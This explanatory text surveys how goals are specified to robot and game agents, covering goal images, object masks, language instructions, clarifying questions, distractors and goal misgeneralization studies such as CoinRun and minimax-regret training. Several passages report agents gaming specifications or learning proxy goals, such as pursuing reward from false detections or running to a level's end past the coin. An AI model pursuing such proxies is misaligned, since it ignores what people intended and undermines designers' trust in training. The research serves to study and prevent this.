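| Grouping | 5 | 10 | 70% | 40% |

In the three-block scenes, the marked points led to seven successes against four in each task, a difference that chance could easily produce. But they also did better in every other setting, including two in which the robot had to separate a block from a cluster.

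Bui and colleagues suggest that in the cluttered scenes, the person making the goal photograph may have accidentally nudged neighbouring blocks, and the policy may then have attended to those shifts instead of the main task. That would be a clear case of overspecification, but they didn't test it. It can't explain the whole gap, because the goal-image policy was already 25 points behind with a single block, when there were no neighbours to nudge. The label may account for some of the difference, since the goal-image policy had to infer the type of push from the picture. A direct test of the nudging hypothesis would use pairs of goal photographs that differ only in whether the neighbouring blocks have moved.

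A policy can also rely on the background of a goal image even when the image marks the target. *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) studies agents in the video game Minecraft that receive a picture with the target highlighted, such as a cow or a block of ore. Earlier methods took this picture from the same game world as the training demonstration. The surroundings could then serve as a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the intended feature. An agent could learn to head for the hillside in the picture instead of looking for a cow.

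Seo and Yoon's remedy is to pair each demonstration with a highlighted picture of the same kind of target from a different world, so that the background no longer helps the agent identify the target. Across three kinds of short task, their agent succeeded without interacting with the wrong kind of object in 39.0 to 47.5% of attempts, about twice the rate of the best alternative. The agent was also trained to locate the target and recognise which stage of the task it had reached, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new pictures alone.

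Always taking the picture from another world also changes what the goal means, because the picture can then specify only *a* cow, not a particular one. Applied to the breakfast table with "mug" as the category, the same procedure would teach a robot to accept any mug, including the blue one.

### Marking the object instead of picturing the result

Another remedy is to mark the target in the robot's current view instead of supplying a picture of the finished scene. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds an object mask to each camera image, a black-and-white layer whose white pixels show where the target is. The system redraws the mask at every step, so it follows the target as the camera moves. The policy needs no information about what the target looks like, and the mask contains no arm pose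 or lighting to imitate.

In simulation, two kinds of robot arm given these masks reached the right object in 99.9% of trials, with both training objects and new ones. Agents given the target's exact 3D position reached it in about 99% of trials, while agents given a close-up photograph of it learned poorly. On a physical arm, a policy trained in simulation got within 15 cm of the target in 96% of trials with familiar objects and 92% with unfamiliar ones.

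Masks rely on another system to find the target. In the physical experiments, that system was a pretrained object detector. If it highlights the blue mug, a perfect policy will reach for the blue mug. Shahriar and colleagues also used the size of the mask as a reward, since a target looks bigger as the camera approaches it. A physical arm trained from scratch with this reward learned to reach its targets when they used one detector. Another detector often highlighted things that weren't the target, and the agent engaged in specification gaming by pursuing the reward from those false detections and failed to learn the task.

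A mask also specifies less than a photograph. It shows where the red mug is, but not that the mug should go beside the bowl or that the robot should hold it by the handle. Shahriar and colleagues describe the resulting skill as reaching rather than general manipulation. They also trained a simulated arm to pick objects up, but the incentive to lift came from separate rewards written for that task. The mask helped the arm find a good grasp position, because the arm earned the mask-size reward only when the target's mask lay between the gripper's fingers.

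### Training the distance on what counts as success

Another option is to keep the goal image and retrain the distance, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos did for two navigation tasks in which a ball has to get round a wall. The original distance often favoured positions that looked close to the goal but were on the wrong side of the wall. They trained a small network to adjust the codes, relying mainly on the assumption that later moments in a successful run are closer to the goal than earlier ones. Success rose from 54% to 98% in one task and from 82% to 96% in the other, with 50 test cases per task.

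This approach needs no list of relevant objects, but the ball was the only thing that moved. The time-based cost function that failed in Meta-World also learned from the order of events, and Sakib and colleagues attribute its failure to the time the arm spends travelling. They had more success with a cost function based on the hand's distance from the object before contact and the object's distance from its target afterwards, which solved 68% of the episodes with exact simulation. When the planner used the learned world model instead, success fell almost to zero because the predictions were too coarse to show contact.

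Hu and colleagues train the encoder itself, so that distances between codes correlate with distances in state variables that the designer has chosen. The robot needs those variables only during training and plans from images alone afterwards. Added to LeWorldModel, this raised success by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points across five tasks with one of their two planners. As a control, they trained the encoder only to make the same variables easy to read out. The gains were less consistent, which supports the view that a readable code isn't enough. *SWIM* (2026) points out that the method weights all the supplied variables equally, so redundant or irrelevant ones also shape the distance. The designer therefore has to decide which variables count, as with a state vector.

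Hara and Suzuki propose a rule for making that decision: train on exactly the quantities in the task's success criterion. During training, a linear readout has to recover these quantities from the code. The designer then discards the readout and leaves the distance formula unchanged. In 2,000 trials per task, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate by 3.5 percentage points on Push-T and by 3.4 on a cube-moving task. The method requires recordings that include these physical quantities, which for objects on a real table would mean motion capture or an estimate from images.

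Training on only some of the quantities that determine success can make an agent less successful. In a cube-stacking task, success required the object to be within 4 cm of its position in the goal image and the robot's hand to be within 2 cm of its own. In a system with a pretrained encoder, training on the object alone lowered success by 7.7 points, while training on both raised it by 4.2 points. Hara and Suzuki ran each condition only once and haven't identified the mechanism.

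The drop in success from training on the object alone came from trials in which the object was already in place and only the hand still had to match. Success fell by 19.8 points in those trials. It rose by 3.2 points in trials where the robot had to move the object, but that change could be due to chance. The person laying breakfast doesn't care where the hand ends up, so she wouldn't count most of the extra failures as failures. A criterion that includes the hand trains the encoder to preserve the arm's pose, a detail she never meant to ask for when she took the photograph.

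## Goals given in language

Someone who tells a robot to "put the red mug by the bowl" names two objects, a colour and a relation, and leaves the rest free, including the light, the arm's final pose and the position of the blue mug. If she gave it a photograph of the breakfast table, she couldn't mark which parts she meant. Words can also express conditions that no single picture can. "On either side of the bowl" covers two arrangements, "any mug" covers a category, and "not near the edge" rules places out. "So that I can reach it" gives the purpose, which a photograph can't show.

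The sentence contains no positions or pixels, however, so the robot has to work out what each word refers to in the scene.

### Four gaps in one request

If two red mugs are on the table, "Put the red mug by the bowl" could refer to either one. This is *referential ambiguity*, uncertainty about which object the speaker means. The speaker may not notice the ambiguity because she is thinking of only one mug.

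Even when it is clear which object a description refers to, it may be unclear whether the user wants that particular object or any object that fits the description. A user who asks a robot for "the red mug" may want a particular mug, such as the one she always drinks from, or she may want any red mug. If her usual mug is in the dishwasher, the robot should wash it in the first case and fetch another red mug from the cupboard in the second.

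*Criterion ambiguity* is uncertainty about which final states count as done. "By" gives no distance, and the request leaves open whether the mug must be upright or the gripper must let go. "Put the red mug" does make clear that the mug, not the bowl, is the thing to move. Some requests are too open for any fixed test. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the automatic subtask scoring in *RoboLab*, their benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, doesn't work for requests such as cleaning up all the laundry, where a person has to judge the result.

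The request also omits what the robot must leave undisturbed. The person laying breakfast would object if the arm knocked the blue mug off the table, but she wouldn't think to mention it in the request. A success test that checks only the requested objects misses such damage too. In one RoboLab run that counted as a success, the policy also picked up an orange, the wrong object, and put it in the bin. Yang and colleagues therefore record wrong grasps, dropped objects and collisions separately from success.

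### What attaches a word to a feature

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each definition led only to more symbols. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who use it. He proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to perception through learned detectors, each responding to features that distinguish members of a category from things the learner might confuse with them. Other symbols could then combine the basic ones, as "zebra" combines "horse" and "stripes".

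A VLA has connections of this kind because it learns from words paired with camera images and actions. But the connections can be wrong, because a detector only has to separate the things the learner has encountered.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made a more radical argument about how little the observed use of a word settles. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist studying an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to undetached rabbit parts. The argument runs as follows:

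1. The linguist's evidence consists of what speakers say, and what they agree or disagree with, in observable circumstances.
2. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a rabbit stage and undetached rabbit parts. Speakers would therefore agree to "Gavagai" in the same circumstances whichever of the three it applied to.
3. The question "Is this the same gavagai as that?" could separate the readings, but only if the linguist already knew how to translate "same". The evidence leaves that translation open too.
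4. All the evidence the linguist could ever collect therefore fits several incompatible translations.

Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what such words refer to. Williams (2008) calls Quine's argument for this the "argument from below" in *Gavagai again*.

A finite set of training pairs, each matching an instruction with correct behaviour, fits many mappings from words to features, so a trained policy may learn the wrong one. Quine's simplified account of how people learn the word "red" is close to reinforcement learning. Society rewards a learner for saying "Red" when looking at something red and penalises the learner for saying it at other times. With "Ouch", the trainer can't feel the learner's pain and has to go by winces and visible blows. The training still works because pain and wincing usually occur together, even though the trainer and the learner can be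 responding to different cues. In the same way, a reward that depends on colour can produce a policy that goes to the nearest mug, if the red mug is always the nearest in training.

The analogy is limited because Quine's alternatives coincide in every possible scene; a rabbit never appears without its parts. "Red" and "nearest" pick out different mugs once someone puts the blue mug in front, and a tester can set up that scene and run the same policy in it repeatedly. If two readings do coincide in every scene, the person giving the goal has no reason to care which one the robot follows. For example, a robot that moves the mug also moves all its undetached parts. But tests are finite too, so they never rule out every other reading.

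### What people leave unstated

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave for the listener to work out. They showed 50 college students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks and asked what they would say to get another person to do the same thing. This produced 750 instructions, which Xu and Wu classified in three ways:

- Task content: the instruction may give an action, a desired outcome or only an intent.
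- Reference: it may name objects and places directly, describe them in a way that the listener must resolve by looking at the scene, or omit them.
- Composition: it may list each movement separately, group several under one verb or describe the whole set at once.

People said less per movement as tasks grew. Instructions for a single movement averaged 9.1 words, and instructions for three or more averaged only 15.8. Every movement has an action, an object and a destination. The share of these elements that people mentioned fell from 95% to 74%, and the share they named directly fell from 89% to 27%. The ratio of separate descriptions to movements fell from 1 in single-movement tasks to 0.21 in the longest ones. Xu and Wu asked for instructions addressed to a person, because people may speak more literally to a robot. The figures therefore describe ordinary speech, and someone whose robot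 often fails might learn to be more explicit.

Xu and Wu then tested three robot policies on the RoboLab tasks, with ten attempts for each task and wording. Their main results are for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The breakfast sentences in the table are illustrations and were not used in the test.

| Wording | Breakfast equivalent | Success of π0.5 | Loss in percentage points |
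|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Put the red mug by the bowl" | 38.0% | – |
| Outcome in place of action | "The red mug should be by the bowl" | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Intent only | "I want my coffee within reach" | 22.8% | 15.2 |
| Objects and places described, not named | "Put the red thing with a handle by the round dish" | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| Object and destination omitted | "Put it there" | 26.9% | 11.1 |
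| *Tasks with several movements:* fully specified | "Put the mug by the bowl, then put the spoon by the bowl" | 23.5% | – |
| Movements grouped | "Put the mug and the spoon by the bowl" | 15.9% | 7.6 |
| Whole set described at once | "Put all the breakfast things by the bowl" | 13.1% | 10.4 |

The policy's performance fell only a little when the words and the scene together still determined the answer, but much more when the policy had to infer the goal or break a general description into separate movements. Across the three policies, each element that was missing altogether lowered performance by an estimated 3.6 to 4.8 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 points for an element that the policy could find by looking. Each movement without its own description lowered performance by 4.4 to 5.2 points. People also omit this information more often as tasks get longer.

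Some of this loss may come from unfamiliar wording. Xu and Wu built the fully specified commands from phrases common in the policies' training data, whereas a language model wrote the others to resemble human speech. A policy may also fail to carry out a complete instruction without misunderstanding it. On tasks with several movements, another policy, π0-FAST, succeeded in 8.2% of attempts when it received all the commands at once and 19.5% when it received them one at a time.

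Success on an incomplete instruction doesn't show that a policy worked out what the speaker wanted. π0.5 kept about 70% of its original success rate when the instruction omitted both the object and the destination. The scene may have made the task obvious, and some policies do the usual task in a scene regardless of the instruction.

Xu and Wu's scheme describes each movement by its action, object and destination, so it doesn't record what must stay undisturbed. The study therefore doesn't measure how often people leave that unstated or how much harm the omission causes.

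### Vague wording and unfamiliar wording

Yang and colleagues also varied the wording of the RoboLab tasks. π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% with the default instructions to 15.3% with vague ones. They argue that a policy that understands the task should do about equally well with either. This expectation is fair only if the vague wording still identifies the task. If the wording allows several outcomes and the benchmark accepts only one, a policy can follow the instruction reasonably and still fail.

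Testing people on the same instructions helps to separate these cases. For *ULN* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2022), annotators shortened detailed directions through buildings in stages until only the destination remained. Other people then followed the directions in a simulator and reached the destination 86% of the time with the full version and 75% with the shortest, so the shortest version usually contained enough information. Two navigation agents succeeded 61% and 66% of the time with the full version but only 33% and 35% with the shortest. The size of the agents' drop is approximate because their two sets of scores come from different routes. Most participants also judged the shortest version more practical to give than the full one.

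Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, tested how the wording of instructions affected π0.5, a policy controlling a physical robot arm. The task was to put an apple in a pan, and the apple was always in the same position. With "Put the red apple in the pan", π0.5 succeeded every time. With "Put the apple away", the arm moved about without heading for the apple. It also failed when the instruction added that the gripper should approach from directly overhead, line up with the apple's long axis and release only over the pan's centre. Chen and colleagues conclude that π0.5 is sensitive to both underspecified and overspecified instructions.

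The other wordings in the test make that explanation less convincing. "Lift the apple and rest it on the pan" worked, but "Take the apple and place it onto the pan" failed, although the two mean the same thing. The three-word instruction "apple on pan" worked, and so did a long, rambling version that described where everything was. The amount of detail doesn't explain this pattern, and sensitivity to particular phrases fits it at least as well. The test covers only one task, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many trials each wording received.

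They gave the same instructions to their own system, in which a language model writes a program to control the arm. It succeeded with all four synonymous wordings but failed with the long version that π0.5 had handled. So whether a wording causes trouble depends on the system as well as on what the sentence leaves open.

### Looking before acting

A robot can fill some gaps in an instruction by gathering more information. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish facts the robot hasn't yet seen from preferences that only the user can supply. Moving the camera may reveal a second red mug behind the cereal box, but only the user can say how close one object must be to another to count as "by" it.

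Liu and Yang tested this on a physical arm with a camera on its gripper. The robot had to choose the right object in nine scenarios, once with each method. It chose correctly in all nine when it could move the camera and ask questions, in seven with each of two methods that asked questions from a fixed view, and in two when it chose immediately.

Both fixed-view methods failed when the requested medicine box was outside the camera's view. In one such scenario, they asked the user about the boxes they could see, and the user's answer led them to a wrong box. The robot that could move its camera told the user that the requested box wasn't in view. When the user repeated the request, it searched elsewhere and found the box.

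Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues gave a four-legged robot 15 tasks in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor spaces (*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, 2026). In one, it had to find the barrel with hazardous contents. It located possible barrels on a map it built as it moved, ruled one out after inspecting it, pulled tarps off the other two and read the signs underneath.

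A language model controlled the robot and kept a written list of what it had confirmed, what it suspected, what it had ruled out and what remained uncertain. The robot succeeded in 13 of the 15 tasks. A version that trusted its first map search and planned without feedback succeeded in 3, and one with step-by-step instructions succeeded in 14. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each task only once, so the difference between 13 and 14 is little evidence that the instructions helped, but the gap between 3 and 13 is large.

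In one failure, the system misread a request for something to carry a robot outside and suggested a packing box instead of a cart. More inspection might not have helped, because both objects can hold a robot and the system couldn't ask the user which kind of carrying they meant.

### When asking helps

A robot has a reason to ask only if it represents more than one reading of the request. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose questions partly by how well the answers would separate the candidate objects and partly by how easy they are for a person to answer. A standard measure of the uncertainty a question can remove is entropy:

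H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the robot assigns to reading i. If it gives each of two red mugs a probability of 0.5, H is 1 bit, and one yes-or-no question can establish which mug is meant. At 0.99 and 0.01, H is about 0.08 bits, so a robot that asks only when H is high will act without asking. If it assigns one mug a probability of 1, H is zero, and the robot calculates that no answer could be useful, even if it has chosen the wrong mug.

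The correct reading also has to be among the candidates, as the missing medicine box showed, and the readings have to differ in a way the user cares about. The person laying the table for breakfast accepts the mug on either side of the bowl, so a robot that asks which side she prefers only delays her.

A system can represent an ambiguity without asking about it. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models questions about images, some of them ambiguous, such as what "the man" is holding when the picture shows several men. On the dataset that tested whether models ask for clarification, the models almost never asked by default. Yet a simple classifier given one model's internal activations could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones with 77.2% accuracy on that dataset and 93.8% on another. The activations therefore carried information about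 the ambiguity, though this doesn't prove that the model had formed two separate readings.

One of the models asked for clarification on 44% of the ambiguous questions when told to ask if the referent was unclear, and on 92% when its activations were adjusted as well. Combining the instruction with the adjustment also led the models to treat clear questions as ambiguous. When Riedler and colleagues used the classifier to decide when to encourage or suppress requests for clarification, the average share of questions the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. These models only answered questions. An ordinary VLA outputs only movements, so it would need another way to ask even if it represented both readings.

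The questions in these experiments were all about which object the user meant. A robot that has identified the red mug may still need to push the blue one aside to reach it. To ask permission, it would have to represent moving the blue mug as something the person might object to. Inspecting an object raises the same problem, since pulling a tarp off a barrel changes the scene before the robot knows whether the owner wanted the tarp left in place.

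## What distractors in training can rule out

A robot that asks about an ambiguous request needs someone nearby to answer. A designer can settle some ambiguities earlier by choosing training scenes, often with distractors, in which the wrong reading of a goal leads to the wrong action.

A distractor is an object or feature that isn't the target but shares something with it or competes with it for the agent's choice. Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, use a broader definition that covers any non-target with no purpose in the task. By that definition, a cereal box at the far end of the breakfast table is a distractor. It may hide the mug from the camera or get in the arm's way, but it does little to teach a robot what "red mug" means. Misleading objects don't have to resemble the target, though. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025)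 notes that a distractor can look different from the target and still confuse a robot. Distractors can compete with the target in at least four ways:

- An object can share a feature with the target, as the blue mug does. Training with it on the table penalises an agent that goes to any mug.
- An object can stand where the target used to stand. If the red mug was always to the left of the bowl and a glass is there now, an agent that learned the place will reach for the glass.
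- An object can have been the target in other training episodes. If the agent has earned reward for fetching the blue mug on request, and the blue mug is on the table when someone asks for the red one, the agent has to use the request to choose between them.
- A background detail, such as a tablecloth or a wall, can have been present whenever the target was. The hillside that could lead a Minecraft agent to its cow is an example.

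One object can compete in several of these ways at once. If the robot takes the blue mug when it stands where the red mug used to be, the robot may be following the shape, the place or both.

### Eliminating readings one by one

Suppose every training scene shows a red cube on the left of an otherwise empty table, and the agent earns reward for touching it. The designer considers colour, shape and side of the table. The agent could be responding to any one of these features, any two or all three, which makes 2³ − 1 = 7 conjunctive readings (readings that require every feature they mention). Three additions to the training scenes rule out all but one of these readings.

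| Training scene | Readings it rules out | Readings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube on the left | None | Red; cube; left; red cube; red and left; cube and left; red cube on the left |
| Red cube on the right | The four that mention "left" | Red; cube; red cube |
| Red cube with a blue cube | Cube | Red; red cube |
| Red cube with a red ball | Red | Red cube |

An agent that follows "cube" has no basis for choosing between two cubes, so it will touch the wrong one about half the time and lose reward.

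The designer varies each irrelevant feature of the target. For each relevant feature, the designer adds a distractor that lacks it but shares the other relevant ones. One change per feature is enough, so ten changes can rule out all but one of the 1,023 conjunctive readings of ten features. A blue ball would have been a poor distractor in the example, because the agent would ignore it whether the goal meant "red", "cube" or "red cube".

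*ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) found this weakness in gSCAN, an earlier dataset of commands for an agent in a grid of coloured shapes. One gSCAN test was meant to check whether a model could combine "yellow" and "square" after learning the words separately. But the model needed both words to identify the target in only 62.7% of the test examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2% and shape alone in 10.6%.

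In their own dataset, Wu and colleagues choose distractors by altering the command and adding objects that fit the altered version. For "the red mug beside the blue bowl", this method would add a green mug beside the blue bowl, a red mug somewhere else, and a blue mug beside a red bowl. An agent that picks the blue mug has attached the colours to the wrong nouns.

Clutter in robot training data is often less informative. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a generator of simulated data for two-armed robots, adds random objects to the table but excludes any that resemble the task's objects in appearance or meaning, to avoid confusing the policy. If the request is for the red mug, it makes sense to exclude a second red mug, which would make the request ambiguous. But the rule also excludes a blue mug, which would have ruled out "any mug" as the goal.

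Random clutter does help in other ways. Rasouli and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA on a physical arm, first with 42 demonstrations per skill showing only the objects the task needed, and then with 45 more per skill that included random distractors. Success in cluttered scenes rose from 47% to 65%, and the share of attempts with a collision fell from 38% to 27%. The extra demonstrations might have helped even without distractors, and the drop in collisions suggests that the robot got better at moving through clutter, which is different from learning what the target is. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), reinforcement learning on images with added random objects made a policy more robust to new distractors and better at the original tasks, though these tests ran in a learned simulator.

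### Six demonstrations with a pink mug

A well-chosen distractor can change a robot's behaviour with very little data. In *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning*, Devin, Abbeel and colleagues (2017) taught a robot to pour from a bottle into a brown mug. A pretrained network picked out regions of the camera image that might contain objects and represented each one as a list of numbers f. The robot attended to each region in proportion to e^(w·f), where w is a list of learned weights. Training adjusted w so that the position of the attended object helped predict how the arm moved in the demonstrations.

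After training with only the brown mug, the robot could also pour into mugs of other colours. When four mugs were on the table, it chose a pink one. That would satisfy someone who wanted any mug, but if the brown mug was required, the robot succeeded only 50% of the time.

Devin and colleagues then gave six more demonstrations of pouring into the brown mug, this time with the pink mug also in view. The pink mug's position didn't help to predict the arm's movement, so training shifted the weights towards features of the brown mug. Afterwards, the robot poured into the brown mug every time, whether the other mug was pink or black and white. (The percentages may rest on few attempts, since in related tests each cluttered scene got only three.)

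The six demonstrations also fit the reading "any mug that isn't pink". The robot had no demonstrations of avoiding a black-and-white mug, so its success in avoiding one is evidence against that reading. The result doesn't show whether the robot would accept a different brown mug.

The same method can broaden a goal. A robot that had learned to sweep up an orange attended only to oranges until a few demonstrations with lemons and limes extended its attention to those fruits. It then ignored an apple, an apricot and a purple cup, but orange and green cups confused it. Devin and colleagues suggest that the cups' round bases may look like idealised fruit. Few people choosing distractors for this task would have thought of the shape of a cup's base.

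### Features nobody listed

The elimination argument covers only the readings on the designer's list. After the three changes above, "neither blue nor a ball" still picks out the red cube in every training scene, but a green cube would also fit it. If the blue cube and the red ball appear together, the red cube is also the only object that shares a feature with each of the others. The red cube might also be the shiniest object, or the one closest to the camera.

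A designer can add these features to the list and choose more distractors, but finite training, like finite testing, cannot rule out every unintended reading. Some unintended reading will always match the intended target in every training scene and something else in a new one.

Many readings of this sort are so contrived that a network is unlikely to learn them. Whether the agent learns the intended reading then depends partly on which features it tends to prefer among those that training hasn't ruled out. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) make the same point about their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*: where training leaves the goal open, an agent will generalise wrongly if its learning biases don't match the designer's intention.

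### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" called for the same behaviour. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

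The agent learned to cope with new obstacles by training on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. For comparison, they calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than that, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin.

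Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent learned to go right or to go to the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

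The amount of variation matters as well as its frequency. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region around the top-right corner. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Placing the cheese a few squares from the corner rules out the goal "go to the corner square" but not "go to that part of the maze".

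### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) use information theory in *PerturBot* to explain why larger datasets may leave a shortcut in place. They consider how many bits the relevant evidence adds about the right decision once the shortcut is known. Suppose the target is a red mug, which is equally likely to be on the left or right of a table, with a blue mug on the other side. If the red mug is always nearer, colour adds 0 bits, however many demonstrations there are. If it is nearer in 98% of demonstrations, colour adds 0.14 bits on average. At 90% colour adds 0.47 bits, and at 50% 1 bit.

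Liu and colleagues tested this idea on a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. After ordinary fine-tuning, an eye-catching object near the camera diverted the policy from the requested target in 68% of 50 trials. They then edited decoy objects into the training images, away from the path of the grasp so the recorded movements were still correct. This reduced the rate to 36%, while a control that used noise and dropout reduced it only to 60%. The full method, which also trained on more detailed captions and on relabelled recordings of failed and random movements, lowered it to 20%.

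The decoys barely reduced another fault. When the gripper closed on nothing, the original policy still lifted it in 82% of trials, and the policy trained with decoys did so in 80%. In successful demonstrations, a lift always follows a grasp, so the correct action after the gripper closes never varies. The robot would need examples of trying again in its training data to learn to do so.

### How rare the telling scenes can be

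In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how rare informative training levels can become before an agent learns a proxy goal instead of the true one. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. For the proxy "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

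Ordinary training can provably fail when distinguishing levels are too rare. Let an agent's return (its total reward in a level, with later rewards counting slightly less) range from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels, and suppose training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

1. In non-distinguishing levels, an agent that pursues the proxy gets the best possible return.
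2. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1 per level, so its average loss is at most α.
3. If α ≤ ε, training may therefore stop at this agent.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. In experiments with three maze tasks, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels did produce agents that pursued the proxy. When the proxy was the corner, agents pursued it until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. The threshold was also about 10% in a task where agents could collect more keys than they needed to open chests. In a task where cheese and a dish usually stood together, it was about 1%.

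These thresholds depend on the setup. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input to make it prominent. When they included it only once, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with smaller shares of distinguishing levels.

### Selecting levels by regret

Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent has high *regret*, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible return in the same level:

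G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The table shows this calculation for an agent that always goes to the corner. It uses the study's discount, which multiplies the reward by 0.999 for each step of delay.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
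| Cheese elsewhere, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting for high regret picks the maze that separates the two goals, without anyone having to know the proxy in advance. Selecting for low return would also pick the maze where the cheese is walled off, which teaches the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected for low return in the corner task, in most runs about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable, and the agents performed poorly even in ordinary levels.

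Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that minimum is therefore within ε of the best possible return in any mix of the available levels. This guarantee assumes the training process can find the levels with the highest regret and that the reward is correct in them.

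Practical methods only approximate this. One samples levels from the ordinary mix, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels, which can turn one rare level into many similar ones. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. Given exact regret values, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

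Longer ordinary training was a weak substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, it gradually corrected the agent's behaviour after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't achieve what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers found by solving each maze. To estimate regret without a solver, they instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. This worked badly in the keys task. Chests were scarce in its distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance, and the estimates of its regret were too low. ACCEL with these estimates did worse than ordinary training.

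Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from the corner task on one maze, with the cheese in each of 122 positions. The better methods worked for more positions, but some agents still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, a method that only selects or copies levels can't find any. ACCEL still worked when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese to a random square. Someone had to make the cheese's position editable, but didn't have to identify the corner as the proxy.

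## Which feature an agent follows when training does not decide

If an agent earns the same reward whether it follows an object's colour or its shape, the reward can't determine which one it learns to follow. The most detailed evidence about what does determine this comes from agents in small simulated mazes. These agents see a picture of the maze and choose a move. They receive no goal specification, so reward alone defines their goal. Applying the results to agents that receive a goal is therefore an inference, and some of the results support it better than others.

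The same ambiguity arises outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent may instead learn to predict which label a human engineer would give, and the two predictions differ on code designed to fool the engineer.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agents ran past the coin, also tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze. In the test, they replaced it with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Both objects were placed at random, so a preference for some part of the maze can't explain the result.

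One possible explanation is that colour is easier to learn than shape, because the agent's input lists the colour of every pixel, whereas shape depends on how pixels are arranged. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute uses features that are simpler or that the network is already biased towards.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem could come from mazes in which it couldn't see the line.

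They built a simpler version in which the mazes are 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, and the objects have pure colours and stay visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. In a typical experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average, compared with about 96 for random movement, so the step counts made it easy to tell a lost agent from one with an unexpected preference.

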